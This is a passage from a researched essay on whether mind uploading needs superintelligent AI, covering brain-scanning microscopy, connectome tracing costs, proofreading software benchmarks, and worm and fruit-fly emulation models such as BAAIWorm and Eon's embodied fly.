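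The plan is to find the neuron rules by matching one kind of data to another. People would still have to design the experiments and the model, but they wouldn't have to work out a separate theory for each type of neuron.

davidad would practice on brain organoids, small lumps of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Researchers can film a whole organoid while its neurons are firing, then slice it, scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the activity they filmed. They could repeat this many times, and the neurons would be genetically human. But as one participant noted, an organoid doesn't do anything. Researchers could teach a worm where to find food before scanning it and then test whether its emulation remembered, but an organoid has no comparable memory to check.

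Even a successful upload might be unable to form new memories. davidad has said that the upload could resemble the patient H.M., who lost that ability after brain surgery, because the software might not include the rules by which synapses change. Such an upload would remember the original person's life until the scan but learn nothing lasting afterward, which would be a serious handicap for a researcher.

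The date also looks optimistic because it leaves little time to build the microscopes. One estimate in the discussion is based on 600,000 microscopes, costing about $120 billion, scanning for ten years. All of them would have to be running by about 2030 for the scan to finish before 2040. The participants suggested starting with six microscopes and multiplying the number by ten each time the method worked on a larger sample, so the project would have to expand five times before the full scan could start.

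Hayworth's dates are guesses about what will happen, while davidad's describes what might happen if money were no obstacle, so none of this directly contradicts Hayworth. His own 2012 proposal calls for a ten-year observatory followed by a ten-year scan. If somebody paid for it, it would take only about two decades, plus the time needed to build the machines and find the neuron rules.

### People and money

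One explanation for slow progress is that few people work on the problem. Fewer than 500 researchers work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that including those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software probably brings the worldwide total to no more than 5,000. Funding, as estimated earlier, is a few tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, it would take 4,000 years to cover the roughly $120 billion cost of davidad's microscopes.

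Some important problems have had almost nobody working on them. In 2014 Hayworth said that the best methods for preserving and staining tissue for electron microscopes worked only on slabs less than a fifth of a millimetre thick. He called this a fundamental roadblock to mapping brains, and knew of one researcher, Shawn Mikula, who was seriously trying to solve the problem. A participant in the discussion of davidad's plan complained that glia, the brain's other main class of cells, get relatively little research compared with "those glamorous neurons", although they may affect how signals travel. Worm emulation has progressed more slowly than experts predicted, but it has also had few people and little investment.

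The shortage affects some parts of the work more than others. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish technologies by who else wants them. Games, business and other sciences pay for faster computers, so those will improve even without interest in uploading. Microscopes and image analysis depend on smaller research budgets. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue samples and working out a neuron's behaviour from its image, have few other uses, so extra money would probably make the most difference there.

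Zanichelli and colleagues want some of it to go to focused research organisations, which are non-profit teams that work like start-ups, with full-time engineers, a fixed goal and a limited number of years to reach it. University laboratories are good at making discoveries but less suited to building a large shared tool or dataset, which takes years of coordinated engineering and may yield few papers.

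Asked how to spend a hypothetical $1 billion, davidad proposed several such organisations. Two would try different ways of labelling membrane proteins. Others would build an X-ray facility for imaging brains, grow organoids containing many types of human neuron, design assembly lines for microscopes, and finish the work on the worm. The $1 billion is less than one per cent of the cost of the microscopes for a human scan, and much of it would be spent on finding out whether such a scan was worth attempting.

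Private investors could eventually supply far more money, since copies of skilled workers would be extremely valuable. Sandberg and Bostrom expect investors to wait for convincing demonstrations and some assurance that they would own what they paid to develop. If so, most of the money will arrive after the hardest scientific questions have been answered, when it can be used to scale up methods that already work.

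### Can money buy missing science?

A critic could still object that money can't buy knowledge nobody knows how to get, and Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree. They write that extra funding helps less when a project is limited by its understanding of the brain than when it is limited by scanning speed or computer power, which it can increase by buying more machines. Extra funding might even do harm by encouraging a team to scan, and so destroy, a human brain before anyone knew what the scan had to record.

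Some gaps in neuroscience can at least be measured. By 2008 scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. From the human genome, they also knew of roughly 150 to 200 receptors, the proteins that detect such chemicals, whose matching chemicals they hadn't identified. Laboratories were matching seven or eight a year, so Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to finish in about 20 years. More laboratories could presumably have shortened that. But biologists had also just discovered that worms use protons as a signal, through a type of protein that the count of receptors had left out, so matching every receptor on the list wouldn't guarantee that scientists had found every signal.

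The best reply to the objection is that experiments on small animals can show what is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring as much as they can of the neural activity, wiring and important molecules in the same individual animal, using worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. Researchers would build a model from these data and test whether it predicts activity they had held back and the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. If it failed, they could add a feature, such as a neuromodulator, and see whether the predictions improved. They could also remove features from a successful model to find out which ones didn't matter.

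This would let people settle by experiment how much detail an emulation needs, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a human scan. It isn't possible yet, because no method can record every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual.

Even with better data, researchers can't tell from a wrong prediction alone what caused the error. The scan might be faulty, the software might have a bug, or the model might lack something nobody has thought of. In the discussion of davidad's plan, one participant worried that researchers would adjust the numbers in a flexible model until it fitted the data, and never notice that the model was wrong.

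Sandberg suggested practising on a case where the answer is known. Researchers would take an artificial neural network that performs a known calculation, disguise it as brain tissue, generate fake scans of it, and see whether their methods could recover the original network. The test would catch errors in scanning and reconstruction, but it couldn't reveal an unknown biological process, because the fake tissue would contain only what the researchers had put in.

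Some lessons from small animals may not apply to people, either. Human brains could depend on processes that flies lack, or that appear only in a large brain. The roadmap covers mice and larger mammals before humans, which would give researchers a chance to discover such processes while a mistake would still do fairly little harm.

This method could fail. If several well-funded teams spent decades working with complete recordings, wiring and molecular data for a fruit fly and still couldn't predict what its neurons would do, the claim that mind uploading requires superintelligent AI would look much more plausible than it does now, when no team has had such data.

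## Imaging a brain and tracing its wiring

Researchers have already preserved, sliced, photographed and traced the whole brain of a fruit fly. A human brain has at least 15 million times the volume. Scaling up depends on how many microscopes people can build, and on whether software can trace that much tissue without millions of people correcting it. It is also an open scientific question whether a picture of the wiring contains enough information to build a working copy.

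### Fixing, slicing and electron microscopy

In animal experiments, technicians pump the preserving chemicals through the blood vessels as the animal dies, then remove the brain and cut it into slabs. Zanichelli and colleagues write that samples a millimetre thick now give reliable results, which is at least five times the limit Hayworth gave in 2014. Larger brains are harder to cut smoothly into such slabs, and a human brain is about 14 centimetres wide.

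The images have to show very small structures. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across, the gap between the two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells) are about 50 nanometres thick. Researchers therefore usually want voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, to be 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer than about 250 nanometres.

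Electron microscopes can show finer detail than light microscopes because they form images with electrons instead of light. Technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out. Some laboratories then cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each one. Others photograph the face of a solid block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photograph the new surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives very fine detail in depth but destroys each layer. Laboratories that collect sections on tape or a silicon wafer can image them again if something goes wrong.

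The resulting images show the outline of every cell, the synapses, and even the tiny packets of chemicals that neurons release across them. They reveal very little about which molecules are present, such as the types of receptor at a synapse or the types of ion channel (proteins that let electric charge through a neuron's membrane). Gap junctions, direct electrical links between neurons, are also hard to see because they are only about 2 nanometres wide.

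### Expansion microscopy

The alternative is expansion microscopy, which enlarges the tissue. Technicians soak a thin slice of brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They then loosen the tissue's own structure and add water, which makes the gel swell and moves the molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. A second round with a new gel enlarges the tissue further. Routine methods enlarge it 4 to 16 times in each direction, and recent ones reach 40. At 16 times, a whole human brain would fill about five cubic metres.

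The best demonstration so far is LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They enlarged mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and photographed it with a standard light microscope, resolving details about 20 nanometres wide and 50 deep. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, software and human proofreaders could trace the neurons about as accurately as in electron microscope images.

Expansion microscopy can also show proteins. Technicians add antibodies that each attach to one kind of protein and carry a dye. Tavakoli and colleagues used them to mark the sending and receiving sides of synapses, to tell synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it, and to find gap junctions. A microscope can distinguish only a few dyes at once, so labelling more proteins means washing out the first set of antibodies and adding another. By repeating this, another group has labelled more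 than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. Doing this for a whole brain would require staining orders of magnitude faster, and each wash risks damaging or distorting the sample.

### Does the scan have to record proteins?

davidad thinks it does, and in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* he begins with the standard argument for ignoring most of what is in a brain. People can react to things quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, a chemical can't drift much further than across the gap at a synapse. Any other signal involved must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue the voltage differences exist only across membranes. So fast thinking must depend on what happens at synapses and membranes, and a scan can leave out a cell's DNA and its internal scaffolding.

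davidad thinks a scan would have to capture differences in what neurons' membranes are made of, though some people conclude that the membranes' shapes and a map of the connections are enough. Proteins set into the membranes turn incoming chemicals into electrical signals, shape those signals, and release chemicals at the far end. He expects at least dozens of these proteins to differ in ways that matter, so the scan would have to record how densely each kind is packed all over the neuron. He was about 70 per cent confident that this would be an obstacle to uploading.

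According to davidad, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung hypothesizes that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, that each type behaves in roughly the same way at every synapse, and that researchers can identify a neuron's type from its shape. If so, electron microscopy would be enough, because researchers could work out the proteins for each type once, in other tissue, and fill them in for every neuron of that type.

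davidad doubts this because of how brains learn. Two neurons of the same type, or two synapses on the same neuron, can differ because of what the person has experienced, and he thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the relative numbers of receptors at its synapses. If so, a scan that recorded only each neuron's type would lose the memories that distinguish an upload from a generic model. He allows that the size of a synapse might reveal its strength, in which case the images would contain the missing information after all.

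There is some evidence that molecular details can be inferred from structure. Tavakoli and colleagues trained an AI model to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from structural images alone, and it was accurate on images it hadn't been trained on. But davidad's objection is about how much of a protein is present, which is harder to measure than where it is.

His own argument also has a gap. Another participant pointed out that glia affect how fast signals travel and how synapses change, so they can influence later thoughts even if they are too slow to carry a thought themselves. davidad put the chance that glia would be an obstacle at about 30 per cent, and noted that the scanned tissue would include them anyway.

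An experiment could settle much of this without scanning a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest measuring how particular neurons in a living mouse respond, then expanding the same tissue and counting the receptors at their synapses. That would show whether synapse size alone predicts the measurements. The work needs careful technique and many mice, but it doesn't obviously need superintelligent AI.

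If many proteins do matter, davidad describes two ways to label them all. One is to repeatedly wash out the dyes and add new ones, provided the sample survives. The other is to join several dyes into a single molecule that works like a barcode, so that a few colours can mark many proteins. He isn't sure the chemistry for the second would work.

### How many microscopes would it take?

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but changing samples and other interruptions lower the long-run average to between 100 and 200 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about twenty of these microscopes, running continuously at an average of 200 million voxels a second each, would take roughly four years to scan 500 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with 10-nanometre voxels.

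That comes to 80 scope-years, where a scope-year is one microscope running for one year. A human brain is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, 2,400 times larger, so it would need about 190,000 scope-years.

The mouse figure is a projection. Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain in this much detail, though some later accounts repeat the figure as if someone had. The arithmetic is correct, since 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, which one microscope recording 200 million a second would image in 79 years. The speed is less certain. At 100 million voxels a second, the human scan would need 380,000 scope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate, in their discussion of a real mouse project, that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, or 200 to 250 scope-years. At that rate, a human brain would need around half a million scope-years.

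Expansion microscopy is slower at present. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and would need 900,000 years to image a human brain.

They were using a standard microscope not designed for speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many. Combining its speed with LICONN's tissue preparation would reduce the total to about 16,000 scope-years. But ExA-SPIM has reached that speed only at a resolution of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the combination a clear way forward, but nobody has shown that it works.

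| Method | Brain volume per scope-year | Scope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | about 6 mm³ | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, LICONN's speed | about 1.3 mm³ | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, optics 56 times faster | about 75 mm³ | 16,000 |

These totals cover one pass over the tissue. If the scan has to record more proteins than one round of staining can show, each extra round adds scope-years. davidad's plan to run 600,000 microscopes for ten years would supply six million scope-years, enough for six or seven passes at LICONN's present speed.

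An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, plus about the same again to maintain over three to five years. If each one lasted five years, scanning a human brain would take 38,000 microscopes and cost between $40 billion and $760 billion, with $100 billion a reasonable round number. Hayworth's 2012 estimate was similar in cost but required 30 million microscope-years. The estimated requirement has since fallen by a factor of about 160, to 190,000 microscope-years, without superintelligent AI.

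ExA-SPIM, the faster kind of expansion microscope, would be much cheaper. Each system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so the 16,000 needed to finish in one year would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion. Spreading the scan over five years would bring that below $1 billion. Chemicals, staff, computers and any repeat rounds of staining would cost extra.

X-ray imaging at particle accelerators might eventually be faster than either method. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten accelerator facilities, has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its images are meant to show details as small as 300 nanometres, so they would miss most of the wiring. The researcher Logan Collins has proposed expanding the tissue first, and estimates that a scan detailed enough to show synapses would then take about a year. davidad points out that X-rays make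 it hard to tell more than a few labels apart, so he would choose them only if the scan turned out not to need to record many proteins.

Storing the images looks manageable. A human brain scanned with 10-nanometre voxels would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), a substantial fraction of the world's roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. However, AI-based compression can already shrink electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes (20 million terabytes). That is a lot for a laboratory but not for the largest technology companies.

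### What researchers have mapped so far

The first connectome, published in 1986, was that of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers combined images from several worms and traced every neuron by hand. A connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, followed almost 40 years later. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes a later, complete map of the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly.

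Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Software has traced the neurons, and people are still correcting them.

No one has come close to tracing the wiring of a whole mammalian brain. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, from a consortium called MICrONS. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of about 1,700 axons. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this proofreading is still going on.

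Two larger mouse projects each aim to map about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. The Allen Institute leads one and plans to run two 91-beam microscopes for five years. The other, led by Harvard with Google among its partners, covers part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Changes in US government funding priorities appear to have affected the Harvard project in early 2025, although Zanichelli and colleagues write that the technical work seems to have continued.

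The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Surgeons removed it from the temporal cortex of a patient with epilepsy, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but when the researchers released the data in 2024, people had fully corrected the software's tracing of only 104 cells.

### Tracing and proofreading

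Those 104 cells show why tracing has held the field back more than imaging has. In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Hayworth said the lack of automatic tracing was the one thing holding back all of connectomics. He quoted the neuroscientist Moritz Helmstaedter's estimate that each of the projects then planned would need several hundred thousand hours of human work. Microscopes were getting faster, but people couldn't trace the images as fast as the microscopes produced them.

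To trace the wiring, software first aligns each image with the next, correcting for folds, stretching and small movements of the sample. A neural network then groups the voxels that belong to the same cell. One common kind, called a flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. Another network finds the synapses and identifies which neuron sends signals and which receives them.

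The software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two different neurons. Even errors that are rare in each image add up, because an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. A single merge can also assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. People therefore check the results, rejoin split neurons and separate merged ones.

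Recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100 a neuron, down from $16,500 in the worm. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. For a human brain to cost $100 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to just over a dollar.

Mammals also have larger and more complicated neurons than fish or flies. Pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex, are among the hardest to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate of 40 hours to correct just the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell's axon, which comes to $400 at $10 an hour. They put the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at $1 billion or more.

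In the human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

That total is very uncertain. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple, so they might take much less time to proofread than the neurons in the sample. The 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex would account for only 56 billion hours. But the sample was a slab 0.17 millimetres thick, so it cut off most of the long axons. In a complete brain, proofreaders would have to follow some of them for many centimetres.

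### What tracing software can do in 2026

The largest recent gain came in 2025 from an AI system called PATHFINDER. It assembles the fragments from tracing software in many possible ways, then uses a second model to identify which shapes look like real neurons. Its developers estimate that it lets people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time. An 84-fold gain would reduce the human estimate from 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion, or about 1.8 million people working for a year. But the developers measured the gain on high-quality images of mouse cortex, and it might not transfer to human tissue.

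Results from 2026 are more modest. *Probe-EM* (2026) presents a tracing method that needs no special training and reduces manual proofreading time by 33.4 per cent. *ContactCut* (November 2026) proposes another way to separate neurons that software has wrongly joined, so these merge errors are evidently still a problem. *SkNeXt enables topology-guided neuronal reconstruction from petabyte-scale microscopy data* (2026) describes automatic tracing for light microscope images that reduces each neuron to a skeleton of points and lines. People still have to correct the skeletons, but they can do so much faster than with solid three-dimensional shapes.

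Li and colleagues tested how well AI models make a proofreader's decisions. They showed the models electron microscope images with one or two pieces of neuron coloured in, and asked whether two pieces belonged to the same cell (a split error) or whether one piece was two cells joined by mistake (a merge error). The right answers came from corrections experts had already made in mouse, fly, human and zebrafish tissue. After training on more than 500,000 such examples, the best models scored about 95 per cent on split errors and 91 per cent on merge errors.

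General-purpose AI models did worse than the best small networks trained for the task. On a smaller set of mouse and fly images, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57 and 76 per cent without special training, where guessing would score 50. The best of the small networks scored between 80 and 95 per cent.

Broad training helped with unfamiliar tissue. Li and colleagues trained small networks and an already broadly trained image-and-language model on data from only mice and flies, then tested them on human images. The general model scored 77 per cent on merge errors, compared with 67 per cent for the best small network. A project to map the first human brain would face the problem of unfamiliar tissue at the start, because so few corrected human neurons exist to train on.

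Even 95 per cent accuracy is far from enough. FlyWire's map of the female fly's brain needed about three million corrections, or roughly 21 per neuron. If a program made 21 decisions about each neuron, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, it would get only about a third of the neurons completely right.

Connectome projects deal with this by accepting some errors. *Autoproof* (2025) explains that nobody can check an entire large map, so teams usually correct the pieces that matter most until the neurons they can identify account for a large enough share of the synapses. That is good enough for studying how a typical fly brain works. It is harder to say how complete a map an upload would need, because the missing fragments might include parts of someone's memories. If Hayworth is right that the brain stores each memory redundantly, an upload could tolerate a fair number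 of errors, but no one has measured how many.

Giving neurons molecular labels could make them easier to trace. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, so that each cell has its own label. If a damaged section interrupts an axon, software can match the labels on either side instead of guessing from the axon's shape. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

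The labels have to be added while the brain is alive, though, so the method wouldn't work on a brain that had already been preserved. One of the better viruses for delivering them reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells when injected into the blood.

### What this step needs from AI

People could not trace a human brain without AI. A project employing 1,000 proofreaders for ten years would have about 20 million hours of work, or less than a second for each neuron. Experts spent 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, about 15,000 times as long. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain carried over, software would still have to improve by another factor of about 180. People would then check only samples and a few difficult cases, and the software would do the rest.

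This is a large gap, but narrow AI is already closing it. The task is clearly defined, researchers can measure each improvement, and every correction a person makes becomes a training example for the next program. Following a membrane through a stack of images does not obviously require general intelligence at any level of accuracy. Some errors happen because a section is missing or torn, and even a superintelligence would have to guess what the lost tissue contained. More careful slicing and molecular labels would help with those errors.

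Building the microscopes would take a great deal of ordinary industrial work. davidad thinks that planning their manufacture and repairing thousands of them would be the hardest part of the project to automate, because it would require something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots by itself. But this work doesn't need to be automated, because people already run factories and repair microscopes.

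So scanning and tracing give little reason to think that mind uploading requires superintelligent AI. The most serious risk is still that people will scan the wrong things, since better tracing software can't recover details the stain didn't mark. Researchers have to find out which proteins change how a neuron behaves before they know which ones to label.

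## Turning a wiring map into a working model

Before a computer can run a connectome, researchers must specify how much input makes each neuron fire, how long the effect of each signal lasts, which synapses excite and which inhibit, and how all of this changes as the animal learns.

A wiring map can leave out much of what is needed to understand even a small circuit. The essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* quotes a history of neuroscience on the stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of about thirty neurons in lobsters. Biologists have known its wiring for decades, and have recorded from its cells and modelled them extensively, but they still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave differently in different animals, and its chemical make-up changes over time.

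Some signals don't follow the wiring. When a mother suckles her young, certain neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes her milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these neurons, so even a perfect wiring map would show them as unconnected. Physiologists took about twenty years to discover that the cells keep in step by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals then drift through the tissue to neighbouring cells.

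### Fast rules: milliseconds to seconds

Many brain models use a very simple rule for how a neuron responds to input, called leaky integrate-and-fire:

τ × d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *I*

Here *V* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, *V*₀ is its resting value, *I* is the combined effect of the incoming signals, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and the voltage of every neuron it connects to rises or falls slightly.

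Simpler models treat a neuron as a single point. More realistic ones divide it into compartments, because its branches combine signals before passing them to the cell body, and use the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the ion channels in the membrane. These models take roughly 100 times as much computing. Physiologists have tested the equations against living neurons for decades, so the general form of the rules for fast electrical signaling is fairly well known. They still don't know how much detail an emulation needs, or what numbers to put into the equations for each neuron.

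Fitting the numbers to recordings of brain activity doesn't work well, because many different sets of values produce the same activity, and more recordings of the same kind don't show which set is right. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose predicting the numbers from images instead. Like davidad, they would train a model on recordings and scans of the same tissue, including recordings of how it responds to drugs. The model would give a range for each number, because a scan never removes all the uncertainty.

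Some evidence suggests this could work. In some kinds of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial fraction of the variation in how strongly the receiving neuron responds. But synapses that look alike can behave differently. Kording and colleagues think the training data would have to cover hundreds of types of cell and synapse, each under several conditions, and no such dataset exists. They compare the problem to protein folding, where AlphaFold succeeded largely because biologists had already built a large, standardised collection of protein structures.

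### Slow rules: hours to days

A brain also changes as it runs. Synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use, and modellers can describe these brief changes reasonably well. Over minutes and hours, some synapses change strength more permanently, and over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones. People learn through these slower changes, which depend on chemistry that scientists understand much less well.

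Most brain models leave the slow rules out, so they might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

Taste aversion shows why short experiments can miss these rules. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes a likely mechanism, which Adaikkan and Rosenblum found in 2015. A new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons of the cortex, one wearing off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds couldn't make sense of the data.

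Many receptors are also hard to model. The easy ones open a channel that lets charge into the cell. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of reactions that can, over almost any length of time, alter almost anything about the neuron, including which genes it uses and how its synapses change during learning.

Small errors in these rules could greatly affect the person uploaded. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and sleep loss makes it harder to retain what was learned. By contrast, people who lose a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. So an upload with imperfect slow rules might seem normal at first and then drift away from the original, much as a person can change during years on a strong drug. It might also enter a state that no living brain could reach.

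### The missing experiments

Slow rules for how synapses change are hard to work out because researchers can't image the same synapse in full detail before an animal learns something and again a day later. Electron and expansion microscopy both destroy the tissue. Researchers can use gentler methods to measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

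The most direct way around this is to use many similar neurons instead of one. A laboratory would grow them from stem cells in plates with hundreds of tiny wells, give each well a chosen stimulus, and preserve different wells at different times. It would then stain the cells and measure their molecules. Each well would give one data point on how a neuron of a given type, in a given state, had changed a certain number of hours after a given stimulus.

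At roughly $30 to $100 a measurement plus equipment, a one-year programme would cost about as follows:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $0.5–1 trillion |

Nobody knows which row applies. Researchers used around a hundred recordings to work out the classic curve that relates a synapse's change to the timing of two spikes. Detailed models of a single chemical pathway have taken thousands of measurements. If each of the thousand or so types of human neuron needs about a thousand measurements and the types can be studied separately, a million would be enough. If a neuron's rules depend heavily on its surroundings and its past, even a hundred million might be too few.

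A million measurements would cost less than many single pieces of scientific equipment, and even a hundred million would cost far less than scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes. Only the number in the last row would cost more than governments might plausibly pay.

Researchers could also simulate the chemistry. A computer can follow the individual molecules inside one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Unlike an experiment, a simulation records the whole course of the change, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than measurements. But a recent simulation of ten seconds in one spine, covering one chemical pathway, took about 2,400 hours of processor time. A simulation covering hours of learning and all the relevant pathways would cost somewhere between $20,000 and $2 million. Better algorithms could reduce that enormously,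 and a superintelligence should be very good at finding them.

### The worm

Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years, and a home computer can easily run a model of its neurons. But nobody has yet built a model that reproduces the worm's behavior in general.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the wiring with models of the worm's muscles and body. The simulated worm can crawl. But in the version that Sarma and colleagues described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm couldn't react to what it touched or smelled. Its builders had direct measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to use data from other species for the rest.

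BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, goes further. It has detailed models of 136 neurons, a body with 96 muscles, and a simulated environment that the neurons sense and the body moves through. The worm wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. Removing the synapses or the electrical junctions between neurons disrupted their activity and made the worm move forward less well, so the network contributes to the movement.

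However, Zhao and colleagues could check their cell models against recordings from inside only five of the neurons. They estimated the other neurons' properties by grouping similar neurons, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and can't learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour and not a digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

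Simeon and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Accuracy improved with more data, and they calculated from that trend that predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from around 8,400 worms.

Zanichelli and colleagues mostly blame the slow progress on missing data. The largest recordings of freely moving worms sample about 150 neurons in the head less than twice a second. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals between cells, and no simulation includes them. They matter even for fast signals. Randi and colleagues switched on neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering over 23,000 pairs. The signals often went where the wiring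 map didn't predict, because chemicals were carrying them outside the synapses.

The worm may be harder to model than other animals in some ways, because many of its neurons don't fire spikes and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses. Still, efforts to model it show that mapping the wiring is not most of the work.

### The fruit fly

Fly models have done surprisingly well with much less detail. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of a fly's brain into a network of more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and used software to guess from images of the brain whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

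Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the wiring map and trained the unknown numbers until the network could detect motion. Its activity then matched recordings from real neurons across dozens of experiments. Kording and colleagues point out that this method is limited because the numbers depend on the task the modellers chose, and a different task might require different ones.

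Training creates a bigger problem when a model has to move a body. In February 2026, Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the connectome of an adult fly as the structure of a controller and trained it by trial and error to move a simulated fly. The controller learned with less practice than networks with other structures, so the fly's wiring seems to help. But its behaviour came from training, and the worm network also learned to walk in a fly's body, so walking is weak evidence that a model works like a fly.

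### Eon's embodied fly

The best-known of these models is still the fly that Eon Systems announced as an upload. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes the more modest claim that the team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing virtual body. Shiu now works at Eon.

Every 15 milliseconds, the system passes simulated tastes and touches to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the fly's more than 1,000 command neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It then passes the result to the body's controllers. The system leaves out the nerve cord, where about 15,000 more neurons turn commands into leg movements. Eon's engineers set by hand how much a given command neuron's firing affects the fly's speed or turning. They call the flickering visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative"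 because it has little effect on what the fly does. They also write that learning, hunger and hormones are largely absent.

Carboncopies Foundation argues that such a body hides the brain model's mistakes, because its controllers turn even a badly timed or noisy command into a normal step. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might walk, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than one until the company published its methods. Hayworth, who advises Eon, wrote that his most important advice had been not to claim a fly upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

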